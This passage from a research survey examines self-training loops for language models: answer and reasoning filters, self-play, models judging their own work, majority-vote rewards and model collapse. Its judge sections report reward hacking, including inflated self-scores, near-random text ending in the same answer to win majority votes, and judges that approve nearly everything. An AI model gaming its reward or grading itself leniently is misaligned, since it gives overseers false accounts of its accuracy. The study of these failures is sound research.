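Here np is the expected number of right answers, γ is a small allowance for unusually hard questions, and K depends on the model and on how certain the guarantee has to be. As p rises, the model has more right answers to train on and the last term shrinks. But it never reaches zero, because np can't exceed n.

For example, when γ = 0 and K/√n = 0.2, a model that starts at 30% accuracy is guaranteed at least 63%, 75% and 77% after one, two and three rounds, and the guarantee then stays at about 77%. If the model starts at 90%, the guarantee after one round is only 79%, so a loss is possible under the theory. If it starts at 4%, the guarantee is zero. Using four times as many questions raises the level where the guarantee settles from 77% to about 89%. Real models may do better than these minimums, so the theory establishes when improvement is assured, but not how large it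 will be.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on GSM8K and on easy problems from DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of computer-generated exercises. The table shows accuracy before and after three rounds.

| Model | GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.0% → 2.7% | 18.9% → 36.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.1% → 5.6% | 37.0% → 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.4% → 13.6% | 55.9% → 70.4% |
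| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1% → 20.2% | 74.0% → 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5% → 30.7% | 85.1% → 92.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.6% → 43.8% | 97.9% → 96.7% |

The two Llama models got slightly worse on GSM8K, where they started with very few right answers, but gained about 17 points each on the easier problems. Qwen3-32B improved on GSM8K and lost a little on problems it had almost mastered. The GSM8K scores are unusually low for models of these sizes, perhaps because the set-up left little room for reasoning, so the table is better evidence of the effect of difficulty than of the models' best performance.

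The amount of data mattered too. Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K fell from 27.5% to 23.5% with 600 questions per round, but rose to 30.7% with 2,400. It reached 32.9% when the model could try each of the 2,400 questions up to 16 times.

An easy-to-hard curriculum is meant to keep problems within reach as the model improves. Easy problems give a weak model plenty of right answers to train on, and the improved model can then solve more of the harder problems. According to the theory, this works best when difficulty rises in moderate steps. If the steps are too small, the order of the problems makes little difference, and if they are too large, the model gets too few right answers at the next level.

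Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds, either on easy, then medium, then hard problems, or on an equal mixture in every round. The strict sequence did better for six of ten types of problem, by up to 10.6 points, and worse for the other four, by up to 6.6. Keeping some problems of every level in each round produced the largest gain, 17.1 points. These results probably overstate how much order matters, because the team left out types of problem for which order made less than a point of difference.

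Gains can also reverse, even with a reliable evaluator. Chen, Wang and Qu cite work by Lin in which a model was trained on programming tasks with a verifiable reward. Its success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, and standard methods for limiting how far training changes a model did not prevent the collapse.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

One possible cause of stagnation is that, as in STaR, solutions with right answers but bad reasoning enter the training data. Xinyu Zhang (2026) tested a stricter filter in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*. A program recalculates the arithmetic in each solution, looks for quantities that change without explanation, and rejects impossible results such as a negative number of people. For example, if a solution claims 9 × 5 = 50 but ends with the correct answer of 45, recalculation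 catches the error that checking only the final answer would miss.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote eight solutions to each GSM8K training problem and trained on those that passed. The table shows its accuracy on separate test problems over five rounds.

| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Answer only | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
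| Answer and reasoning | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

The stricter filter rejected about 34% of the solutions that had the right answer, so in the first round the model had less training data and scored slightly lower than with the answer-only filter. But its accuracy kept rising after the answer-only loop had levelled off. The improvement also carried over to harder problems outside the training data. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 51.2% with the stricter filter and to 46.2% with the answer-only filter.

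The filter is much less strict than a proof checker. It accepts a solution if at least 80% of the calculations it can read are correct, so some solutions with errors get through. If it can't find any calculations, it passes the arithmetic automatically. It also can't check whether the method suits the problem. The comparison with the unfiltered version is uneven as well, because that version trained on one random solution per problem, about a sixth as much data as the answer-only version.

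The experiment is good evidence that a better evaluator can keep a loop improving for longer. It does not show that the model acquired new abilities, because making fewer arithmetic slips would also raise its score on problems it could already sometimes solve. Unlike Strozzi's study, the experiment did not compare the models when each had many tries at each problem.

### Evidence of new ability

The best argument that self-training can extend what a model can do is that gains in reliability on single steps compound over a long problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the success rate per step to 70%, it solves the problem about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).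 The model can now sometimes solve a problem that looked impossible, even though it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

They tested this with invented systems of algebra, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models trained only on single operations and then attempted problems that chained two to five of them. Some problems that had been practically unsolvable became solvable, and success on the chained problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps (0.69 to 0.96). Some skills got worse, including certain single operations, because the training rewarded average performance.

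Whether this counts as new ability depends on how many tries the original model gets. At 0.24% per try, it would solve the five-step problem at least once in 128 tries about 27% of the time, and in 1,000 tries about 91% of the time. Strozzi would call that amplification. But on a 20-step problem with a 30% chance of getting each step right, the chance of success per try is about one in 29 billion, too low to find a right answer by sampling. Raising the success rate on each step to 90% would solve the whole problem 12% of the time. So for long problems, the distinction between using an existing ability better and gaining a new one matters little in practice.

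STaR produced a similar result in 2022. The model solved many sums with nine- and ten-digit numbers, although it had trained only on shorter ones.

Longer training may matter too. Strozzi cites ProRL, a 2025 study in which a model trained with prolonged reinforcement learning on varied tasks had higher pass@k than the original model at every k tested, and solved some problems that the original had always failed. ProRL's training ran for thousands of steps and included measures to keep the model exploring, whereas Strozzi's model had two short rounds. Strozzi's warning about false zeros applies to the problems the original model had always failed, but it doesn't explain why pass@k rose at every k tested.

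Cai and colleagues found a large gain with a method that targets the problems a model can't solve. They gave each model 256 tries at every training problem, then picked ten that it solved only after many tries and ten that it narrowly failed to solve. The model trained on a teacher's worked solutions to these twenty, then went through ordinary reinforcement learning. Three such rounds raised pass@256 on three maths benchmarks by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

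This isn't pure self-training, because the worked solutions came from a teacher, which may also be the source of some of the new ability. Pass@256 is also a generous measure on the two of the three benchmarks that use AIME problems. Answers to these problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. But the original models had the same advantage, so guessing alone is unlikely to account for the gain.

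### Self-play with a reliable checker

Board games provide the clearest case of self-training that went far beyond its starting point. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and using no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

At each turn, AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggested moves and a search explored how the game might continue. The search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone, so the network was trained to predict the search's choices, along with the winner of the game. The improved network then made the search stronger. Zelikman and colleagues cite expert iteration, a closely related method, as an inspiration for STaR.

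This arrangement avoids three of the obstacles that held back the language-model loops. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the model soon lost its advantage as a judge of its own answers, but in Go every round of search gives the network better moves to learn from. The difficulty also rises with the network's skill, because its opponent improves at the same rate. The rules of the game determine the winner, so mistaken judgments along the way can't change what counts as success.

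For language models, self-play usually means the model sets its own tasks and then tries to solve them. DeepMind's AlphaProof did this with formal mathematics during the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It generated variations of the six contest problems, trained on proofs and disproofs that the Lean proof checker had accepted, and solved three of the originals. This shows that the approach can work outside games, but the result doesn't separate the effect of training from that of the system's very large search.

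A proof checker can reject every false proof, but it doesn't determine which problems a model attempts. A model that sets its own problems could keep producing trivial variations of ones it has mastered, or problems it can't solve. Neither kind is useful for training with the RLVR method described above, because a group of answers gives no signal if they are all right or all wrong. The part of the system that sets the problems therefore needs its own reward for finding ones that the solver gets right only some of the time.

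## When the model is its own judge

Go and formal mathematics have rules that determine what counts as success, but most tasks do not. The easiest substitute is to let the model grade its own work. But as with self-written tests, whatever caused the model to make a mistake may also cause it to mark the mistake as correct.

Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 91% of the accepted answers are right. A judge that shares the misconceptions behind the wrong answers might accept 80% of them instead, and then only 72% of the accepted answers are right, barely more than the 70% without a judge. The second judge also approves 87% of all answers, compared with 69% for the first, so the model appears more accurate when the judge is worse.

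### Inflated scores during revision

The early measurements of this effect used models that are now well out of date. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models translate sentences from Yoruba and three other languages into English, then grade and revise their own translations for ten rounds. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation. They defined a model's self-bias as how much higher, on average, it scored its own translations than an independent measure did.

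A graduate student rated a sample of the translations from Yoruba and found no measurable improvement after ten rounds. Over the same rounds, GPT-4's self-bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. One sentence described mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 wrote that four non-diabetic rats had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this translation at −11. Two revisions later the error remained, and GPT-4 had mainly replaced "At this point" with "Presently" and "added" with "elaborated". The human rater's score was still −11, but GPT-4 had raised its own score to 0, the maximum.

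Part of the growth probably comes from how the loop selected revisions. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model scored it higher, so the loop tended to keep versions the model had overrated, just as repeatedly picking the top scorer on a test favours variants that got lucky. This would inflate the scores even if the model had no preference for its own work.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found that a judge's scores also depend on its conversation with the author. They used one model as both author and judge to revise 23 college application essays over five rounds, and three people graded each version using the judge's instructions. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. But a second GPT-3.5 judge, which took no part in the revision and saw one essay at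 a time, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, although a test with so few essays could miss a moderate gap. The human graders saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation.

GPT-4's scores diverged less from the human ones than GPT-3.5's, but later work gives limited support for the idea that the problem fades as models improve. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a 2026 paper, *Self-Trained Verification*, which starts from the premise that revision loops still stall when the judge's scores inflate and accuracy stagnates. They also cite SoundnessBench, where twelve frontier models showed a pervasive optimism bias when assessing research proposals. Those proposals came from other people, so today's judges may be lenient in general as well as biased toward their own work.

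### Rewards from a majority vote

Inflated scores do more lasting damage when a model trains on them. *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, introduced the basic design, in which a model writes several answers to each prompt, grades them, and trains to prefer the ones it graded highest. The updated model then writes and grades the next round, so its judging can improve along with its writing. Chen, Wang and Qu call this the first widely noted training loop that was genuinely recursive.

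In maths, a model can reward itself without reading its answers. It solves each problem many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards every attempt that reached it. Zuo and colleagues introduced a version of this, "test-time reinforcement learning" (TTRL), in 2025. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 from 66.4% to 85.2% when the model voted over 64 answers. After training, the model's single answers were right more often than the original model's votes.

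This is puzzling, because the vote contains no information from outside the model. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward causes the sharpening described earlier. On any one problem, it drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the model training on many problems at once, all of which change the same weights. In their measurements, a problem's own label caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch caused the rest. If the correct labels in a batch of B problems push the weights in a shared direction, their effects add up in proportion to B. If the wrong labels push in unrelated directions, their effects partly cancel, and the total grows only as √B. Quadrupling the batch size then halves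 the influence of the wrong labels relative to the correct ones.

To test this, they deliberately reversed some correct rewards and measured the effect as a cosine, which is 1 if the average training update still points in the correct direction and 0 if it points in an unrelated one. Reversing about 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at 1. Reversing the same share by a rule, so that the longest right answers lost their reward and the shortest wrong ones gained it, lowered the cosine to 0.29. Reversing about 30% by this rule made the update point slightly away from the correct direction.

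Errors from majority voting behaved like random errors. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its own majority votes for 20 steps, then tested it on 66 hard problems that were not in its training data and that its majority vote had gotten wrong before training. Its majority answer was now correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as expected by chance. Training on correct labels still worked better, raising majority-vote accuracy on MATH500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on majority votes raised it to 77.2%. Wilson and colleagues also note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so other models might gain less.

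### How agreement replaces accuracy

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues ran majority-vote training for much longer. On DAPO, a set of about 17,400 maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first improved about as fast as it did with correct labels. Its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Because all its attempts agreed, they all earned the reward.

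*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples of wrong answers from Qwen2.5-3B that received full marks. In one, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0.

Collapse seems to depend on how many problems the model trains on. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but that models consistently learned to exploit the reward with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on a simplified model in which every problem has two possible answers, A and B. If p is the probability of answering A and three attempts vote, the average push toward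 A is proportional to:

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when it is below, so each problem moves toward whichever answer is ahead. Suppose half the problems lean toward A and half toward B, and the model acquires a slight general preference for A. While p is between about 0.21 and 0.79, a small increase in p strengthens the push toward A or weakens the push toward B. The general preference therefore reinforces itself as long as most problems are in this range.

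Each problem eventually settles on an answer and largely stops responding to the others. But with N problems, each one gets only 1/N of the training, so settling takes N times as long. Every problem contributes to the general preference, which grows at the same speed whatever N is. It takes over if there are more problems than a critical number:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the initial preference, λ measures how strongly it affects each problem, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Halving λ roughly quadruples the number of problems the model can train on safely. In a small Transformer, Ding prevented collapse by removing the shared direction from the network, and restoring that direction made the collapse return. In predicting individual runs, however, the theory did no better than a rule that always predicts collapse.

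A larger batch cancels errors only if they push in different directions. A preference for one answer pushes the same way on every problem, which is why a larger dataset causes collapse instead of cancelling the error. Wilson and colleagues found signs of this kind of shared error even early in training. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors from majority voting added up slightly faster than random errors would have, though much more slowly than the correct signal.

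### Confident mistakes

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, show why self-assigned rewards are least reliable where the model is most confident. When a model rewards its own answers by majority vote, every reward is correct if the majority is right. But suppose it answers a problem 16 times and only two answers are right. If six attempts agree on the same wrong answer, the vote rewards those six and not the two right ones, so half the rewards are wrong. If 12 attempts agree on it, 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong.

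The direction of the errors also matters. When Tan and colleagues added a fixed total amount of error to correct rewards, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. When models assigned their own rewards, they tended to drift toward rewarding wrong answers.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards from different sources. The table shows average results on six maths benchmarks.

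| Source of the reward | Accuracy per attempt | Solved within 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's own verdicts | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Two-model ensemble | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Training the model on its own verdicts roughly halved its accuracy. Training it on the majority vote made single attempts more accurate, but the model then solved fewer problems within eight attempts, as one would expect if training mostly made the answers it already gave most often more likely.

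### A judge that approves nearly everything

A model rewarded by majority vote can increase its reward only by changing its answers, whereas a model that uses the same weights to answer and to judge can also increase it by judging more leniently.

Suppose a model writes good answers 60% of the time, and as a judge it approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. Its average reward, the share of its answers that it approves, is 0.66. If it learns to write good answers 80% of the time, the reward rises to 0.78. But the reward also reaches 0.78 if the model writes no better than before and starts approving 60% of its bad answers. Training on the reward alone therefore doesn't favor the first change over the second.

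Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, observed what they call "always-yes collapse" while training Command R7B, Cohere's language model, to follow instructions. For each prompt, another model had written a checklist with items such as whether the answer has exactly three bullet points or avoids a certain word. Command R7B wrote the answers and also decided whether they met each item. Its score on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements software can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps.

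They give two reasons for the collapse. First, the model judges with the same habits it writes with, so it is likely to be overconfident about the kind of answer it tends to produce. It can therefore do well on an ordinary test set and still be unreliable on the answers it has to grade. Second, writing and judging share weights, so an update meant to improve the writing can also make the judging less strict.

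### Separate and frozen judges

The obvious remedy is a judge that training can't change. Dash and colleagues tried several, and the table compares them with the shared judge. The runs differ in length, so small differences in their results mean little.

| Judge | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.9% |
| Same model, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Frozen copy of the initial model | 200 | 73.8% |
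| Same model, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| Rule-based software | 200 | 87.2% |

The frozen copy prevented the collapse, but the model learned nothing from it. Much of the remaining gap between the GPT-OSS judges and the rule-based software came from the generated checklists. When the researchers replaced them with the true requirements, the scores with the two GPT-OSS judges rose to 85.9% and 86.6%.

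Freezing worked better for majority votes. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on every problem before training and used those labels throughout. Training was much more stable than with constantly updated votes and reached about the same accuracy. A vote over many attempts is usually more accurate than a single attempt, so the model can still learn from frozen votes. But in experiments by Wilson and colleagues, labels from the frozen model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but moved the model much less in the direction that correct labels would have.

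A separate judge can also be biased toward confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models, which are trained to score answers, by adding random confidence ratings to the answers. The reward models systematically favoured answers with high ratings.

### Calibration and ensembles

Tan and colleagues reduce the influence of any one model's confidence by training two copies of the model on different parts of the data and pooling their answers in a common vote. They also adjust the reward to how reliable the vote seems. If s is an answer's share of the vote and α is the ensemble's confidence in the majority answer, every answer receives (1 − α)s, and the majority answer receives an additional α. With α = 0.6, an outvoted answer with a quarter of the vote receives 0.10 instead of nothing, so a correct minority answer still gets some credit.

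With the same total number of answers per problem, the ensemble reached 37.5% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for a single model's majority vote. Removing the ensemble lowered accuracy more than removing any other part of the method. Rewarding each answer by its share of one model's vote, without the second model or the confidence adjustment, gave only 27.1%. After training, the researchers merged the two models into one, so using the result takes no extra compute.

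*JURY-RL* (2026) uses a majority vote only to choose a candidate answer, which a formal verifier then checks. If the check is inconclusive, the method penalises the majority answer and gives some reward to the others, so that unproved agreement doesn't reinforce itself.

### Stopping before the collapse

A small number of correct answers can show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used their correct answers only to track accuracy. Accuracy on these problems peaked at almost the same step as on the other tests, so stopping there preserved nearly all the gain. But early stopping can't raise the peak, which on DAPO was about 75% of what training on correct answers eventually achieved.

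Choosing easier problems let the model train longer. The researchers kept the third of the DAPO problems on which the original model's attempts agreed most, which they could identify without knowing any answers. The model then trained on them for three full passes without collapsing, and its accuracy came close to that of a model trained on the whole set with correct labels. This fits Ding's theory, in which confident models resist a shared preference and a smaller set of problems gives that preference less time to grow.

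### Improving the judge along with the model

A frozen judge may eventually become too weak to grade the model, which is a reason to train the judge too. Dash and colleagues did this with four safeguards. They trained the model as a judge on examples with known verdicts, had it vote several times on each checklist item, added examples from its current answers, and penalised it for approving items in answers that had failed overall. With known verdicts, three votes and a light penalty, the model scored 75.6% on IFEval. Adding current answers raised the score to 76.3%, and increasing the votes from three to eight raised it to 77.0%.

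The objection to such methods is that a judge trained by the loop may learn the loop's errors. In this experiment, the model's own votes supplied the labels for the current answers. If at least 75% of the votes on an item were "yes", the item became a training example of a met requirement. A mistake that the judge makes every time is therefore treated as correct in its training data, and collecting more votes doesn't fix it because that only reduces random errors.

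*Self-Trained Verification* also focuses mainly on improving the judge, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, another 2026 system, changes its evaluation criteria as its agents improve. For Chen, Wang and Qu, the most consequential open question about self-rewarding methods is whether training the judge in this way escapes the circularity or only moves it. Adding another judge to assess the first raises the same question, unless the new judge has information the others lack.

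Ding's experiments include a small case where one failure replaced another. To stop the Transformer from giving every problem the same answer, Ding rewarded it for using the possible answers about equally often. This removed the imbalance, but the answers then followed another shared pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell.

The best reply to the objection is that judging can be easier to teach than writing. Some verdicts are easy to obtain from outside the model, and a judge that learns from them may apply the skill to answers that nobody has labelled. Dash and colleagues' experiment uses known verdicts in this way, and the paper lists the need for them as a limitation. The verdicts also have to be updated as the model changes, because a judge that learned to catch earlier mistakes may miss the ones that training has since introduced. To test for this, people or software could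 label a fresh sample of the model's answers after each round and measure the share of bad ones that the judge accepts. If that share rises along with the reward, the judge is getting more lenient.

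## Model collapse and the loss of the original data

The collapses in majority-vote training began with a biased reward. A model can also degrade when nothing scores or selects its output, because each version trains on text that the previous one generated. Rare material, such as dialects, unusual diagnoses and minority opinions, usually disappears first.

The best-known study of this process is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare events, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. They trace both to three sources of error that build up over generations:

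- **Finite samples.** Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains a certain dialect word, and the next model trains on 3,000 generated sentences. Even if the first model reproduces the original proportions perfectly, there is a 5% chance that none of the sentences contains the word. No later model will then see it.
- **Limited models.** Some models can't represent the data, however much of it they have. If a dataset contains the heights of toddlers and adults, and a model can fit only one bell curve, it will give the highest probability to heights in between, which hardly anyone has.
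- **Imperfect training.** Even with unlimited data and a large enough network, the training procedure may not find the best weights.

Shumailov and colleagues consider the first source the primary one, and a simple calculation shows that it can cause collapse without the other two.

### Variance lost to sampling

Take a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with variance σ₀². Draw n samples from it, fit a new normal distribution to their mean and variance, draw n samples from that one, and so on. The variance of a sample is the average squared distance of its points from their own mean. The points lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this figure is slightly too small on average:

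E[sample variance] = (1 − 1/n) × true variance

Each generation treats the last estimate as the truth, so the shortfalls multiply. After t generations, the expected variance is:

E[σₜ²] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ₀²

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰), while with n = 1,000 the same loss takes about 1,000 generations.

The mean also drifts at random, with an expected squared step of σₜ²/n in each generation. After t generations, its expected squared distance from the original mean is (1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵗ)σ₀², which reaches 63% of the original variance after 100 generations. The distribution therefore narrows around a mean that tends to move further from the original, and nothing in the loop corrects the drift.

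The standard correction for the shortfall is to divide by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the variance. This keeps the expected variance constant, but only because a few runs end up with a very large variance. In a typical run with n = 100, the variance still falls to about 36% of its original value after 100 generations, compared with about 13% without the correction. Shumailov and colleagues used the corrected formula in their theorem and proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1.

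Larger samples slow the loss. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk of the model's parameters and concludes that the sample has to grow every generation to prevent collapse. It has to grow faster if the estimates are biased. In the example above, starting with 100 samples and doubling the number every generation would limit the expected loss of variance to about 2%, however long the loop ran.

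Language models train on trillions of tokens, so sampling error probably hardly matters for common words and facts. It matters more for rare ones, such as facts about a village that only three documents mention, where the sample size is effectively three.

### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then gave it each 64-token block of the original text and had it write the next 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset the same size as the original. The next generation of the model trained on that dataset and wrote another in the same way. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

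They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When later generations saw none of the original text, perplexity on real Wikipedia articles rose from 20 to 28. That is a clear loss, though still far better than the 115 the model scored before any fine-tuning. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, there was only a minor loss. (These models trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

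The text got worse in two ways. Later generations produced more passages to which the first model would have assigned high probability, and some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The researchers generated text with beam search, which may have sped up the decline because it keeps the most probable continuations at each step and so tends to leave out rare wording. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists a low temperature and a small number of candidates among the settings that remove rare text from generated data. The researchers also discarded all or most of the original data, which a developer has little reason to do.

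### Replacing data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep the original data. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset as large as the original. In one condition the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other the researchers added them to all the data collected so far. They then trained the next model from scratch on the resulting dataset.

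Error on test stories rose from generation to generation when new synthetic stories replaced the old data, but it stayed level or fell when they were added to the old data, for every model size and both temperatures the researchers tried. The larger size of the accumulated datasets doesn't fully explain the difference. When the researchers replaced the old stories with a purely synthetic set as large as the accumulated one, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

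They explain the difference with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns its weights from T real examples. It then labels the same inputs itself, with fresh random noise of variance σ² added, and the next model learns from those labels. If E₁ = σ²d/(T − d − 1) is the error of the first model, the error of the nth model is:

Replacing: Eₙ = E₁ × n

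Accumulating: Eₙ = E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ E₁ × π²/6

Under replacement, every round adds its full share of noise to the noise from earlier rounds. Under accumulation, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the dataset when they arrive, so their noise shifts the weights by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² to the squared error. Those fractions sum to at most π²/6, or about 1.64. If the old data are discarded but the synthetic dataset keeps growing, each round adds 1/i instead, and the sum grows without limit. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's.

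| Models trained | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Accumulation limits the error but does not eliminate it. The hundredth model's error is 63% higher than the first's, and further rounds will not reduce it because nobody has added new real data. Accumulation also worked less well for one type of image generator trained on photographs of faces. Its error kept rising slowly. Its faces still varied in major features such as gender, but it seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

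Adding new data to the old is closer to what developers do in practice than replacing it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes anchoring the training data in real human data as the standard protection against collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point to three versions of Meta's Llama models, whose training data grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion. The totals don't show how much of the earlier text remained or how much of the new text came from models, but they are hard to reconcile with a loop that discards its old data each time.

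### How much synthetic data is tolerable

The researchers who had first proved the steady growth of error under replacement replied that mixing in real data is not enough. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) also analyse linear regression, but with a dataset in which a fixed share p of the examples is synthetic. When there are many more examples than inputs, the error is approximately:

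error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of examples and c² measures how much the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the true one. Adding data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error eventually stops falling. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and stress that it can happen even when only 1% of the data is synthetic.

A small share of synthetic data, however, does little harm until the model is very accurate, because the floor is low. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 inputs. With 1% synthetic data the floor is 0.0001, the same error as training on a million real examples. With 10% it is 0.01, the same as training on 10,000. In the paper's test with GPT-2 models on children's stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement, and the researchers expected it to plateau with more data.

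The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model has collapsed if its error grows without limit over the generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues say it has collapsed if more data no longer help. They also make different assumptions about the synthetic data. The floor exists because the mismatch c² stays the same however much data there is, as it would if one flawed model had generated all the synthetic text. The mismatch can shrink if better models generate better text.

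Results from large-scale training also depend on the kind of synthetic data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that adding rephrased versions of existing text could make a model learn considerably faster, while adding textbook-style material generated from scratch often made the model worse. The first result is evidence against the claim that all synthetic text is harmful, but the paper covers only one round of training.

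Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, consider many rounds in which some new real data keep arriving. They again use the normal distribution, but accumulate the samples and mix real and synthetic ones without labels, much like text from the web. They prove that any fixed share of real data above zero is enough for the estimates to converge to the truth. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), by contrast, cites evidence that small fixed shares of real data are not enough.

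The speed of convergence may explain why both can be right. As long as less than half of the new data is synthetic, the error in the mean falls at the usual rate, so doubling the data halves the squared error. At 90% synthetic, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and the error rises by a quarter before it starts to fall. At 99%, halving the squared error takes about 10¹⁵ times as much data, so no one could run a loop long enough to benefit from the guarantee.

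The same calculation shows how valuable it would be to have labels marking which samples are real. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulated setting, using a pool of a million samples, 100,000 of them real, estimates the mean only about as well as using 100 real samples. With labels, one could pick out and use all 100,000 real samples. Developers can't reliably pick out the real text in recent web data, but they can keep text they collected before language models came into wide use.

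### An outside signal that fades

If even a small share of real data is enough in the long run, perhaps the share can shrink toward zero. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, begin with a loop that has no outside signal at all. If a model with output distribution Q trains a successor R only to imitate it, the successor's expected loss is:

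H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term, the entropy of Q, doesn't depend on the successor. The second measures how much R differs from Q and is zero only when they are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy of Q, and any difference comes from sampling or training error. Repeating such a loop can at best preserve the first model's fidelity, which is a serious problem for recursive assurance.

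They then add an outside signal. In each round, a share αₜ of the training target comes from the true distribution P and the rest from the current model:

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

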